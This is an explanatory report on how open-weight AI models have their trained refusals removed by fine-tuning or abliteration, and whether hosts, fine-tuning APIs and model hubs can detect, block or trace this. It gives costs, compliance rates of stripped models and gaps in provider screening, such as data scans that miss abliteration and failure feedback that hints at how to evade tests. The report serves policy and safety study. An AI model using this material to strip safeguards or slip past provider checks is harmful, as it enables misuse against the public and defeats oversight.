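# Can notebook services, fine-tuning APIs and model hubs police the removal of AI safeguards?

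## How safeguards are removed and who could intervene

Safeguard removal means changing an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it stops refusing requests its developer trained it to refuse. It mostly involves large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, and it alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Some people remove safeguards to get help with cyberattacks or violence. Others do it for research or security testing, or because refusals interfere with ordinary work.

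At some point, most people who remove AI safeguards rent computing power, pay a service to train a model for them, or share the result on a download site. The companies that supply these services are intermediaries, and each has some chance to notice what a customer is doing and intervene. That chance depends on what passes through the company's systems.

### What safeguards are and why they come off

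Developers make a language model in two broad steps. They first train it on a vast body of text, which produces a model that can continue almost any passage, including a dangerous one. They then train it further on much less material, a step called post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, sharpens particular skills and teaches it to decline certain requests. Post-training can change a model a great deal. On the download page for *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and change), the Chinese company Z.ai credits post-training with every gain over the previous version, including scores that more than doubled on tests of exploiting software flaws.

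Safeguards include refusal taught in post-training and filters, which are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and stop it if it looks harmful. Developers add safeguards when they worry that people could misuse a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies strengthened the safeguards on models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

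According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the weights. Screening and monitoring are separate programs that anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out.

A model's trained refusal behavior is stored in the same numerical weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who can change the weights can change that behavior. People do this either by fine-tuning or by abliteration.

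Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it for routine tasks, such as teaching a model their product names. The model learns to imitate the examples, so training it on examples of an assistant that complies with every request erodes its refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, review the early experiments, in which Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to do this, and Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a customer can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to.

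Abliteration suppresses refusal by editing a model's weights directly, without training examples. It works because refusal depends on a fairly narrow part of the model's internal activity, and suppressing that part leaves most of the rest unchanged. An intermediary could read the file of examples that comes with a fine-tuning job, but abliteration has no such file, so a check on training data misses it completely.

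### One job in five stages

Suppose a person wants a copy of GLM-5.3 that no longer refuses requests. They first download the model from a model hub, a site where users publish and download models. Hugging Face is the best-known hub. The model's weights span 141 files and need data-centre hardware, as Vonk (2026) points out in the blog essay *Open weights, no brakes*.

The second stage is renting a computer. A notebook service such as Google Colab lets users run code on its machines through a web page, often for free, which is enough for small models. A GPU cloud rents out whole machines fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic of training. For a model of this size, the customer would need many GPUs.

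In the third stage, the customer changes the weights by running their own code on the rented machine. Someone who would rather not write code can use a fine-tuning API, a service that trains a model on data the customer uploads, for both the second and third stages. In the fourth stage, the person may publish the changed model, usually by uploading it to a hub under a new name. The last stage is running the model, either on a rented machine or through an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers and charges by use. The hub page for *GLM-5.3* links to notebooks on Colab and its rival Kaggle, to inference providers and to programs for running models locally, so nearly everything the job requires is a click or two from the original files.

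Each company can see whatever it must handle to do its part of this job. The table shows what each could technically inspect. How much a company actually inspects depends on its staff, contracts and privacy promises.

| | Notebook service | GPU cloud | Fine-tuning API | Model hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Renting computing, changing weights | Renting computing, changing weights, running | Changing weights, sometimes running | Getting the model, publishing |
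| Code | Yes: it stores the notebook and runs it | Only by looking inside the customer's machine | The service runs its own training code | Only files uploaded with the model |
| Data | Whatever the user loads into the session | Only by looking inside the machine | Yes, all of it | Only if the uploader publishes it |
| Weights | Yes, while the session lasts | Only by looking inside the machine | Yes, before and after training | Yes, every uploaded file |
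| Model behaviour | Any output that appears in the notebook | No, unless it looks inside the machine | Yes: it can test the result before handing it over | Only if the hub runs the model itself |
| Account | Yes, often just an ordinary login | Yes | Yes | Uploaders yes; downloaders only with gating |
| Payment | Only on paid plans | Yes | Yes | Usually none |

Gating, in the last column, means making users identify themselves or accept conditions before they can download a model.

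Fine-tuning API providers see by far the most, because they hold the training examples, the original model and the modified model at once. GPU cloud providers see little beyond who pays and how many GPUs run for how long, so removing a model's refusals can look the same to them as training it to sort invoices. Notebook services could read much of what their users run, but they often know little about free-tier users beyond an email address. Model hubs hold the finished model but, unless they run it, they must rely mostly on the uploader's description.

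### What it would mean to police this

"Police" can mean four things here, and a company may manage one without the others. Detecting means noticing that a job or file removes safeguards. Blocking means refusing the job, ending the session or taking down the file. Deterring means making people give up beforehand because they expect to lose an account or have their name attached to the result. Tracing means finding out afterwards who did it.

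Of the four services, only a fine-tuning API is well placed to detect, block, deter and trace the removal of safeguards. Some of these APIs screen both the uploaded data and the finished model. A GPU cloud may detect nothing but still trace a customer months later from payment records, if an investigator supplies a date and an address. A hub can easily detect that a model's safeguards have been removed when the uploader advertises it, but may leave the model up because its rules allow it. Closing a free notebook account blocks the current session but deters few people who can open another account in two minutes.

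Stopping a job also matters more in some places than in others, because model weights are files that can be copied freely. Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, everyone else needs only a hub and somewhere to run the model, and can skip the third stage. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk. If a notebook service or GPU cloud stopped nine in ten such jobs, the person who completed the tenth could still supply the modified model to the other nine.

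### Closed models, open weights and the private machine

All of this assumes that the job passes through an intermediary. With a closed model it must, because the owner keeps the weights on its own servers. Short of stealing them, others can change them only through a fine-tuning service the owner chooses to offer. Attackers can still misuse such a service, and Toh and Jain cite Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API. But the changed model stays on the owner's servers, under a known account. Toh and Jain argue that the owner can find the attack and revoke the result, and that neither is possible with open weights.

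A hub can take down a stripped open-weight model, and a cloud provider can close the account of the person who made it, but nobody can reach the copies. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model, and copies can run on private systems beyond any monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, also warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the predecessor of GLM-5.3, that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards.

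Intermediaries therefore cannot police changes made on a private machine. When somebody downloads a small open-weight model and changes it on a computer at home, the hub is the only intermediary involved, and the download looks like any other. If the person then keeps the result to themselves, there is no fourth stage to inspect either.

GPU clouds and inference providers, however, have the most leverage over the most capable open-weight models, at least for now, because those models are so large. Few individuals own the hardware that GLM-5.3 needs, so most people who want to modify it, or to run it afterwards, must rent. This leverage is limited, since a company, university or state with its own data centre doesn't need to rent, and neither does a criminal group that has broken into one.

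Until it released the weights, Z.ai alone decided who could alter GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### What removal achieves and what it costs

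Two sets of tests from 2026 give some idea of what a person gains by removing a model's safeguards. In July the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism reported on the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Its testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had catalogued. The testers worded each request in three ways and asked it as a single written question, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. Two of the 27 were stripped models, which outsiders had made from open-weight originals and posted for download, and the testers compared them with the originals.

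The stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests, so removal left almost no protection. Ordinary safeguards were themselves only partly effective. Across the whole sample, models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and about a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Compliance ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on how the testers worded the same request.

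Two models are a small sample, and a compliance rate does not measure the quality of the answers, which removing safeguards can reduce. Models with their safeguards removed have performed measurably worse than the originals and have behaved differently in ways unrelated to refusal. Removal also gets harder as models grow. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether the newest and largest open-weight models would remain usable afterward.

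On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported tests of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The testers tried three ways to get around the model's refusals in simulated settings, 50 times each. Two left the model's weights unchanged, and it complied 64 and 92 percent of the time. After the third, abliteration, it complied every time, according to the figures Vonk sets out.

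The change was greater for clearly harmful requests. The original refused more than 90 percent of them and the edited version between 2 and 12 percent, with no drop in its results on science questions. The work took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400, and the company estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours and $1,200. Both figures work out to $2 an hour, an ordinary rental price, and 64 GPUs can supply 2,200 hours in about a day and a half, so a cloud company would have no reason to examine such an order more closely.

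A well-equipped team avoided the loss of performance that earlier work had found, at least on science questions, the only measure Vonk reports. That is a narrow check, and the edited model might have got worse at something else. Removing the safeguards costs more than it did for Llama 2, as expected for a much larger model, but one determined person could still afford it.

Fasano and colleagues write that the same three attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But only one of the three actually tested the model's resistance, because Anthropic's interface does not permit the second and the third requires weights that Anthropic does not release. The result mostly measures the value of keeping the weights private, which is a fair point in favour of closed models but a poor guide to whose refusals are better trained.

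It also shows that an attacker could get GLM-5.3 to comply most of the time without changing its weights. An intermediary that prevented every abliteration of this model would therefore still have left much misuse possible.

How useful a model stripped of its safeguards is to an attacker depends on what the model can do. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic measured the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit.

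Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company gains if readers conclude that open weights are dangerous. Vonk raises this objection but grants that the concern may be sincere. A more factual objection is that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports this in *GLM-5.3*, drawing on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. It does weaken any claim that disaster immediately follows a release, but it is weaker evidence that misuse is rare, because attackers seldom disclose their tools and a model on a private machine leaves no log for anyone to find.

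### Legitimate reasons to remove safeguards

A good part of the demand for removing safeguards is legitimate, so an intermediary that detects a removal cannot treat it as proof of criminal intent and block it on that basis.

Security testing is the clearest case. A company that hires people to break into its own systems wants them to use what real attackers would use, so a model that declines to write an exploit doesn't help them. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had designed its protections to distinguish harmful activity from fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised testing. A model has trouble making that distinction because the same request may be harmful or legitimate depending on who sends it and whether the system's owner agreed. Developers recognise the need for such testing, and vetted organisations can get a closed model with its cyber safeguards removed. Fasano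 and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. Z.ai says it wants to serve small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software. These groups are less likely to pass a large company's vetting, so an open-weight model may be the practical choice for them.

Researchers also need models with their safeguards removed. Measuring how easily a model's refusals can be removed requires removing them, as Anthropic's staff did to produce their figures for GLM-5.3. Evaluators also switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, because refusals would hide its capabilities. The American models compared with GLM-5.3 were tested this way. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work, requires access to the weights.

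Other people complain only that the model refuses too much. Refusal training teaches a model to react to how a request looks, and harmless requests can look alarming. A nurse may ask what dose of a drug is lethal, a novelist may want a convincing poisoner, and a moderator may need a list of slurs to filter. Someone who meets such refusals every day may, out of irritation, download a model with its safeguards removed and never ask it for anything dangerous.

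Some customers remove safeguards by accident, as the experiments with harmless training data showed. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records may end up with one that refuses less, and would probably want to know. This gives the provider of a fine-tuning API, which can test the finished model, a reason to tell the customer what it found before deciding whether to close the account.

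## What notebook services and GPU clouds can see and block

A notebook service or GPU cloud runs its customers' code on its customers' data, so it has to guess a job's purpose from the traces the job leaves. Most of these traces show the kind of work, such as training a language model, but not what the model is learning.

### The traces a job leaves

Code is the most informative thing these services can see. Colab users keep their notebooks in Google Drive or load them from the code-sharing site GitHub, so the code usually remains after the session ends. Someone reading it could often tell that it trains a language model. It is harder to tell whether the training removes refusals, because the same program works with any set of examples. Abliteration code is more distinctive because few ordinary jobs edit a model's weights directly, though researchers who study the inner workings of models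 also do this.

Most notebooks begin by installing packages, which are software that other people have published. A host can automatically compare the package names with a list to identify those built for a single purpose, such as removing safeguards. But students and companies everywhere use the general fine-tuning packages, so a host can infer very little from finding one.

The name of the downloaded model shows whether the user is starting from an ordinary model or from one whose safeguards somebody else has already removed. A notebook service can read that name in the code. A GPU cloud that watches only the network sees just the hub's address and the amount of data transferred, because connections to model hubs are encrypted. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes, so the cloud could guess the model's size but not which model it was.

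Processor load is an even weaker sign of purpose. Training a model, rendering a film and simulating a protein all keep a GPU busy until they finish. The *Acceptable Use* guide from Raff, a small hosting company, allows customers to run a processor at 100 percent indefinitely if the workload is genuine, but Raff cannot determine that from load alone.

Network traffic is most useful for detecting work that depends on constant contact with other machines, such as file-sharing or flooding a website with requests. A fine-tuning job needs the network mainly to download a model at the start and perhaps to upload one at the end. Account history can reveal repeated behavior, such as a tenth account on the same payment card or a second warning for the same program. But someone who removes a model's safeguards once, from an account they have used for coursework, has no suspicious history.

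### What privacy, contracts and encryption put out of reach

A host may be able to read users' content without having permission to. Google's general terms of service, which took effect on July 30, allow its automated systems to analyse users' content for spam, malware and illegal material (Google, 2026). A notebook that fine-tunes a language model does not obviously belong in any of those categories.

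Google can also see code through Colab's built-in AI assistant. In the April 2026 version of its Colab *Frequently asked questions*, Google says it collects users' prompts to the assistant, along with related code and output, and that human reviewers may read them. It also says it stores this material for up to 18 months in a form that no longer shows who provided it. A reviewer might therefore recognise a removal job but could not use the stored record to trace the user.

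Google runs each user's code on a private virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others) and deletes the machine after it has been idle for a while. The training data and changed weights are deleted with it unless the user has saved them elsewhere. An investigator who looks a week later might find the notebook in Drive but not the model it produced.

On a GPU cloud, customers usually control the whole rented machine, and many of them put medical records or unreleased products on it. A provider that inspected these machines at will would soon lose customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, cites Bernabei and colleagues for the view that monitoring computing raises privacy problems even where it is technically feasible. Ansari adds that monitoring each question put to a model raises worse privacy problems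 than monitoring each training run. Even so, checking training jobs would still mean opening customers' files.

Some providers also sell confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a customer's memory encrypted while the job runs, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) wants to use this hardware for safety by combining it with attestation, in which a chip produces a verifiable record of what it has run. Unless attestation is required, confidential computing just stops the host from seeing the data and weights.

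### The Colab ban on deepfake training

Google has already banned training deepfake models on Colab. Deepfakes are fake videos that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Models that make convincing ones need more memory than most home graphics cards have, so hobbyists trained them on cloud GPUs, which Colab offered for free.

In May 2022 Google added deepfake training to Colab's list of forbidden activities without announcing it. TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes* reports that a developer of DeepFaceLab, a popular deepfake program, found out when he tried to train a model and got an error message. The message began "You may be executing code that is disallowed" and included a warning that this could restrict his future access to Colab, along with a reference to the list of prohibited actions.

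The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* reports that DeepFaceLab triggered the warning but FaceSwap, a less widely used program for the same purpose, did not. Both programs train deepfake models on a GPU, so a check on processor load probably would not have distinguished them. Google was more likely comparing users' code with a list of known programs, which is consistent with the warning's reference to disallowed code. This is an inference, because Google declines to describe its abuse detection, saying that people try to take advantage of the free computing.

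A list like this takes little effort to run and rarely flags an unrelated job. Users also learn immediately that they have been noticed, which may deter casual users better than a ban that is easy to miss in the terms. But the list misses any program not on it, as happened with FaceSwap within weeks of the ban.

Google did not explain the ban. Matt Tora, who helped develop FaceSwap, doubted that the reason was ethical. He thought Google wanted to keep long training runs from filling up a free service for AI researchers. The Decoder also reported that Google listed deepfakes among the restrictions for free users but not for paying ones, so it was unclear whether the ban applied to subscribers.

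By April 2024 that uncertainty had gone. In the version of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* from that month, the company divided its prohibitions in two. On every machine that Colab manages, paid or free, it banned

- hosting files or serving media and websites unrelated to the notebook
- downloading torrents and other peer-to-peer file-sharing
- connecting to remote proxies
- mining cryptocurrency
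- denial-of-service attacks and password cracking
- using several accounts to get round limits
- creating deepfakes.

On free machines, Google also banned remote control, distributed computing workers, chess training, and using Colab mainly through another web interface. Users could lift these restrictions by paying. Chess training is harmless, so the free-tier list was plainly meant to limit cost. Google gave a similar reason for restricting the web interfaces people used to generate content, which it called "popular and impressive" but too demanding for free accounts. It commonly cut those sessions off.

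Deepfakes were on the list of activities that Google banned even for paying users. Tora's explanation therefore looks incomplete, at least by 2024, since a shortage of free GPUs is no reason to turn away paying customers. However, cryptocurrency mining was on the same list, so Google may have banned activities for commercial as well as ethical reasons.

The Decoder expected the ban to do little to slow deepfakes, because many other cloud companies rented out powerful GPUs cheaply. No published figures show how much deepfake training stopped and how much moved elsewhere.

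### Whether Colab's rules cover safeguard removal

No item on the April 2024 list mentions fine-tuning or removing a model's safeguards. In the 2026 version of the page, Google kept the two lists separate and still refused to explain how it detects abuse. Google quietly changed the lists in 2022, and it could quietly add either activity later.

The closest wording is in Google's general terms, which ban jailbreaking (talking a model into ignoring its safeguards), adversarial prompting and bypassing protective measures. But the ban concerns abuse of Google's own services and systems, and a user who retrains another company's open-weight model on Colab hasn't bypassed any of Google's protective measures. Another clause forbids using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine learning models. This could apply to a removal job whose training examples came from a Google model,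 but it would also apply to a harmless job that used them.

Google could still act under broader rules. It reserves the right to take down content that could harm its users or other people, and to suspend an account whose owner's conduct causes harm or liability to others. A model stripped of its safeguards that helped somebody commit a crime might well fall under these rules. They let Google respond once it knows about a case, but they don't explicitly forbid safeguard removal, so they are unlikely to deter anyone.

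Google (2024) also says in Colab's additional terms of May 2024 that it does not monitor or control "third-party offerings", which include outside software libraries and content. A model from Hugging Face would seem to be covered. Lawyers write such disclaimers to limit liability, and this one does not stop Google from checking downloaded models, but nothing in it suggests that Google considers doing so its job.

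Users can also avoid Colab's limits while still using its interface. Google directs people who want fewer restrictions to its paid cloud service, or to connecting the notebook page to their own computer. If they use their own computer, Google may still store the notebook, but the training runs on hardware it doesn't control.

### Kaggle, molab and a paid rental firm

Kaggle, which Google also owns, offers free GPUs through a similar notebook, but users must first verify a phone number, according to fast.ai's course guide *Kaggle*. Climatematch Academy's *Using Kaggle* adds that notebooks need the same verification to reach the internet. An unverified account therefore can't download a model from an outside hub or use a GPU to train one. Requiring a phone number slows a banned user's return and gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't show what a verified user is training.

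A newer notebook service, molab, has rules that closely resemble Colab's. Its maker, marimo, bans mining, password cracking, deepfakes and "any kind of subjectively problematic media content" in *molab restrictions on use* (2026), last updated in June. It also refuses accounts from about two dozen countries and regions, including China and Russia. The rules do not list safeguard removal. Marimo may ban an abusive account without notice, and the owner then has 14 days to appeal. If the owner does not appeal, marimo permanently deletes the account and its data, which could destroy the evidence needed to trace a model stripped of its safeguards.

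GPUhub rents out GPUs and says it mainly serves education and research. Its written rules are firmer than those of the notebook services, at least on mining. Under its *Anti Mining Agreement* (2025), GPUhub may monitor patterns of resource use, and it suspends service as soon as it suspects mining. It notifies the customer within 24 hours and asks for an explanation. A customer who turns out to have mined pays a penalty equal to everything they spent on the machine. If GPUhub suspects a crime, it may keep the files and give them to the authorities.

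GPUhub's checks on AI work begin when a customer's service is accessible from outside. In its *Custom Instance Agreement*, the firm says it will monitor the content such services expose, suspend accounts over illegal material and report suspicious activity to the police where it sees fit. Customers bear full responsibility if they use AI to generate illegal material that spreads online. A chatbot that openly served such material could attract GPUhub's attention, but someone who trained a model privately, downloaded it and closed the account would have exposed nothing for the firm to monitor.

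Free and paid hosts therefore differ mostly in what they can do after a violation, since GPUhub can freeze a customer's balance and collect a penalty. Neither learns much more than the other about the purpose of a training job.

### The precedent of cryptocurrency mining

Hosts do have long experience with one unwanted workload, cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn coins by performing enormous numbers of calculations, and most of the income goes to electricity and hardware. On a free account the host pays for both, so free computing services attract miners.

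Cryptocurrency mining is fairly easy to recognise. It runs at full capacity for as long as the host allows, uses software with few other purposes, and must stay connected to a mining network for the miner to earn anything. A host can combine these signs, and nearly every host has a reason to, because the miner is spending the host's money. GPUhub bans mining programs from its machines. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* policy allows mining only with written consent, and GitHub groups it with spam and other bulk automated activity.

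Even so, miners operated on a large scale. In October 2022 the security company Sysdig described one operation that used about 3,000 accounts on GitHub, Heroku and Buddy, which let developers run code for free. The following January another security company, Palo Alto Networks, reported that the same operation had used more than 130,000 accounts. At its peak the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Sysdig's count was too low by a factor of more than 40, even though mining is much easier to spot than safeguard removal.

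Hosts responded largely by limiting free computing. In 2021 GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, began requiring a payment card from new users who wanted free computing time. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022 after complaining about the effort it spent on fraud and abuse. Staff at Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, wrote in the forum thread *Vast.ai* that they had replaced a $20 sign-up credit with a $2 credit, given after they checked a new customer's email and billing details. They said they might raise the credit again, depending on the balance between legitimate users and people using it to mine cryptocurrency.

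These measures work because a miner needs many free hours to make a profit. One hour earns almost nothing, so a host can make mining unprofitable by raising the cost of each account slightly, without catching every miner. But a person removing a model's safeguards needs only one successful run. Vast.ai's smaller credit still paid for about a day of GPU time at then-current prices, far more than a small removal job requires.

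### Twelve minutes on one processor

The size of a training job follows from a standard estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

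Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.5 million tokens, or 3,000 examples of 500 tokens each, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. At $2 an hour, the computing costs 40 cents.

Google lets a free Colab notebook run for up to 12 hours, which can be more than enough time to remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites work by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training, for less than $0.20. Even on a chip ten times slower, the 8-billion-parameter job would take two hours. A host that shortened sessions enough to prevent this would also end most of the coursework that free notebooks exist to support.

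Governments set their computing thresholds for a different purpose, and removing safeguards takes far less computation than they cover. Ansari lists the main ones: 10²⁶ operations for reporting under a US executive order that is no longer in force, and 10²⁵ for the European Union's presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The example falls short of the American figure by a factor of 1.4 billion and of the European one by about 140 million. Even the 2,200 GPU hours that Anthropic used to strip GLM-5.3 come to only about 8 × 10²¹ operations, assuming each chip ran ten times faster than the one in the example. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the American threshold.

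The thresholds work reasonably well for identifying the few companies that train the largest models. Lowering them far enough to catch safeguard removal would also catch almost everyone who trains a model. Gomes lists caps on unattested computing, an idea credited to Petrie and colleagues, among the hardware measures against safeguard removal. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the cap would have to be below 12 minutes on one chip. Logging attested runs looks more practical, because it could help an investigator afterwards without stopping anyone's work, but it requires chips and agreements that most hosts don't have.

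Suppose a student trains the same model on 3,000 examples to answer questions in Welsh. The student installs the same packages, downloads the same 16 gigabytes, uses the same GPU for the same 12 minutes, and produces a file of the same size. The host could tell this job from one that removes safeguards by reading the examples or questioning the finished model, but both require looking inside the customer's session. For abliteration, the host could examine only the code and the model.

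A notebook service could still warn users who run well-known removal tools, as Colab warned users of DeepFaceLab. This would probably deter some casual users. Since some users would have good reasons for the work, it would make more sense for the service to ask them to explain it than to ban them automatically.

### How much removal happens on free notebooks

No one has published a count of how often people remove safeguards on Colab, Kaggle or any other free notebook service. Removal requires little enough computing to be possible on these services, and the mining figures show that people will abuse free computing in bulk when it is profitable.

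The missing number matters to the argument about whether hosts should try harder. Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people from services that somebody can at least partly audit to places where nobody can. The evidence includes chip smuggling, the spread of programs for running models at home, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This makes it plausible that determined users would move elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about hobbyists on free notebooks, who may not own a suitable GPU and might give up.

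Outsiders could count the public notebooks that contain known tools for removing safeguards, but that count wouldn't show how often the notebooks are run. Google could estimate use better by counting the Colab sessions that load those tools, with the same kind of check it appears to have run on DeepFaceLab.

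## How fine-tuning APIs screen data and test the resulting model

Unlike a notebook service or GPU cloud, a fine-tuning API provider can readily inspect both the training data and the finished model. OpenAI and Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, have both used this access to screen jobs, and they publish outlines of their process.

When a provider screens a fine-tuning job, it approves the account, scans the uploaded data, trains the model, tests the finished model for safety, decides whether to release or block it, and monitors how the customer uses it. Each check gives the provider something new to examine, so it can catch a harmful job at a later check that it could not have recognised at an earlier one.

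### Approving the account

When a customer signs up, the provider has no data or model to inspect. It can still refuse people it has already banned and collect payment details that may help it trace a customer later. OpenAI set a low bar for access in 2024, when it opened GPT‑4o fine-tuning to every developer on a paid plan (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024).

To fine-tune a model, Azure customers need a subscription and the right permissions. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, some users may train a model but only an owner may deploy it (make it available for use). The customer's administrators assign these roles, so the rule guards more against a careless employee than against a dishonest customer.

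Microsoft is more selective with some newer models. In May 2026 it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which the model learns from graded answers, to what it called "gated" general availability. Providers can also verify an organisation's identity, but a verified customer may still upload a harmful file.

### Scanning the training data

Azure scans the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness before fine-tuning starts, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If the scan finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

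OpenAI checks files at this stage too. A customer quoted the rejection message in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* on OpenAI's developer forum. The message listed two possible grounds: the file contained too many examples that broke OpenAI's usage policies, or it "attempts to create model outputs that violate" them. The second ground is broader because it also covers what the training would produce.

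Only software could screen training data at the scale these services allow. Google accepts tuning files of up to 10 million text examples for its Gemini models, and a person reading one example every ten seconds would need about 14 working years to read them all. There are also many fine-tuning jobs to screen. When OpenAI announced new features for its API, it said that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023.

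Scanning the training data can stop a customer with a clean record from training on openly harmful material before the provider has spent anything on computing. But a file's contents are an imperfect guide to its effect on the model. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, and they contain nothing for a scan to flag. A scan may also flag a file full of violent threats that a company needs to train a model to detect them.

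The four content categories that Microsoft lists, which include violence and hate, don't cover computer crime, so a scan based on them could pass a file of working exploits. Yet help with hacking is one of the main things people might want from a model like GLM-5.3.

The provider learns little more from training. Microsoft shows customers the training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the examples. A falling loss means the model is learning the examples, whether or not they are harmful.

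### Testing the finished model

After training, the provider can test how the model responds to prompts. This can reveal damage from data that looked harmless. It also captures the combined effect of several fine-tuning jobs, which matters because Azure lets customers fine-tune an OpenAI model they have already fine-tuned.

In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company divides its test into 13 categories:

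- hate
- hate combined with threats
- harassment combined with threats
- violence
- sexual content
- sexual content involving minors
- instructions for self-harm
- expressions of intent to self-harm
- advice on committing illicit acts
- propaganda
- sensitive data
- highly sensitive data
- other advice that breaks OpenAI's policies.

Each of the thirteen categories has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. The "illicit" category is broad enough to include hacking, though OpenAI's example is a request for shoplifting tips.

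OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds or the number of questions in each category. It describes a fixed pass mark and does not mention comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. A model can become much worse and still pass a fixed mark. For example, if a category allowed 5 percent of answers to fail and 1 percent of the original model's answers failed, fine-tuning could quadruple the failure rate and the model would still pass.

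Azure tests the finished model by simulating conversations with it. Microsoft says it tests the original models the same way, and it looks for the same four kinds of content as in the data scan. It describes the method in more detail for a related tool that customers can use to test their own applications. That tool uses one copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned for the purpose, to attack the application and another to grade the responses. For most harms, the grades run from very low to high.

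Using one model to test another makes it affordable to check every job, but the result depends on which questions the attacking model generates and how well the grader judges the answers. If the attacking model and the grader come from the same family, they may miss the same problems. In studies, the share of harmful jobs that such checks catch varies widely.

If the model produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, Azure won't deploy it. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has allowed them to loosen the filters on models they already use. They also cannot avoid the test by pausing a job on an OpenAI model, because Azure runs its safety evaluations before it makes the partly trained version available.

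Both companies tell customers which categories a model failed, and OpenAI suggests using the results to decide where the training data needs work. Honest customers would struggle to fix the problem without this information, but it also gives anyone trying to evade the test some idea of what it detected.

Microsoft stores only the evaluation's verdict, deployable or not deployable, and retains no training data for the purpose of the test. This helps protect privacy when, for example, a hospital trains a model on patient records, but it makes it harder for an investigator to find out six months later why a model failed, unless the customer has left the original file in their account.

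### Monitoring the model in use

A test before release covers only the questions in the test. A model might pass because its general behaviour has barely changed, and its owner might then use it to write hundreds of extortion letters. Monitoring can reveal such misuse because it covers what the customer actually asks. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. This gives the company another chance to act if a harmful model passes the initial tests or if the tests later improve.

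Google describes its monitoring in more detail, though for its generative AI services generally, not fine-tuned models specifically. Automated classifiers check for signs of abuse. If they find any, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised staff may read them and ask the customer for an explanation. A customer who ignores the problem or repeats it may lose access.

Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. These tend to be large companies with their own lawyers and security staff, so Google may reasonably consider them less risky. But the exemption means that Google's strongest evidence of misuse comes mainly from customers on its standard terms.

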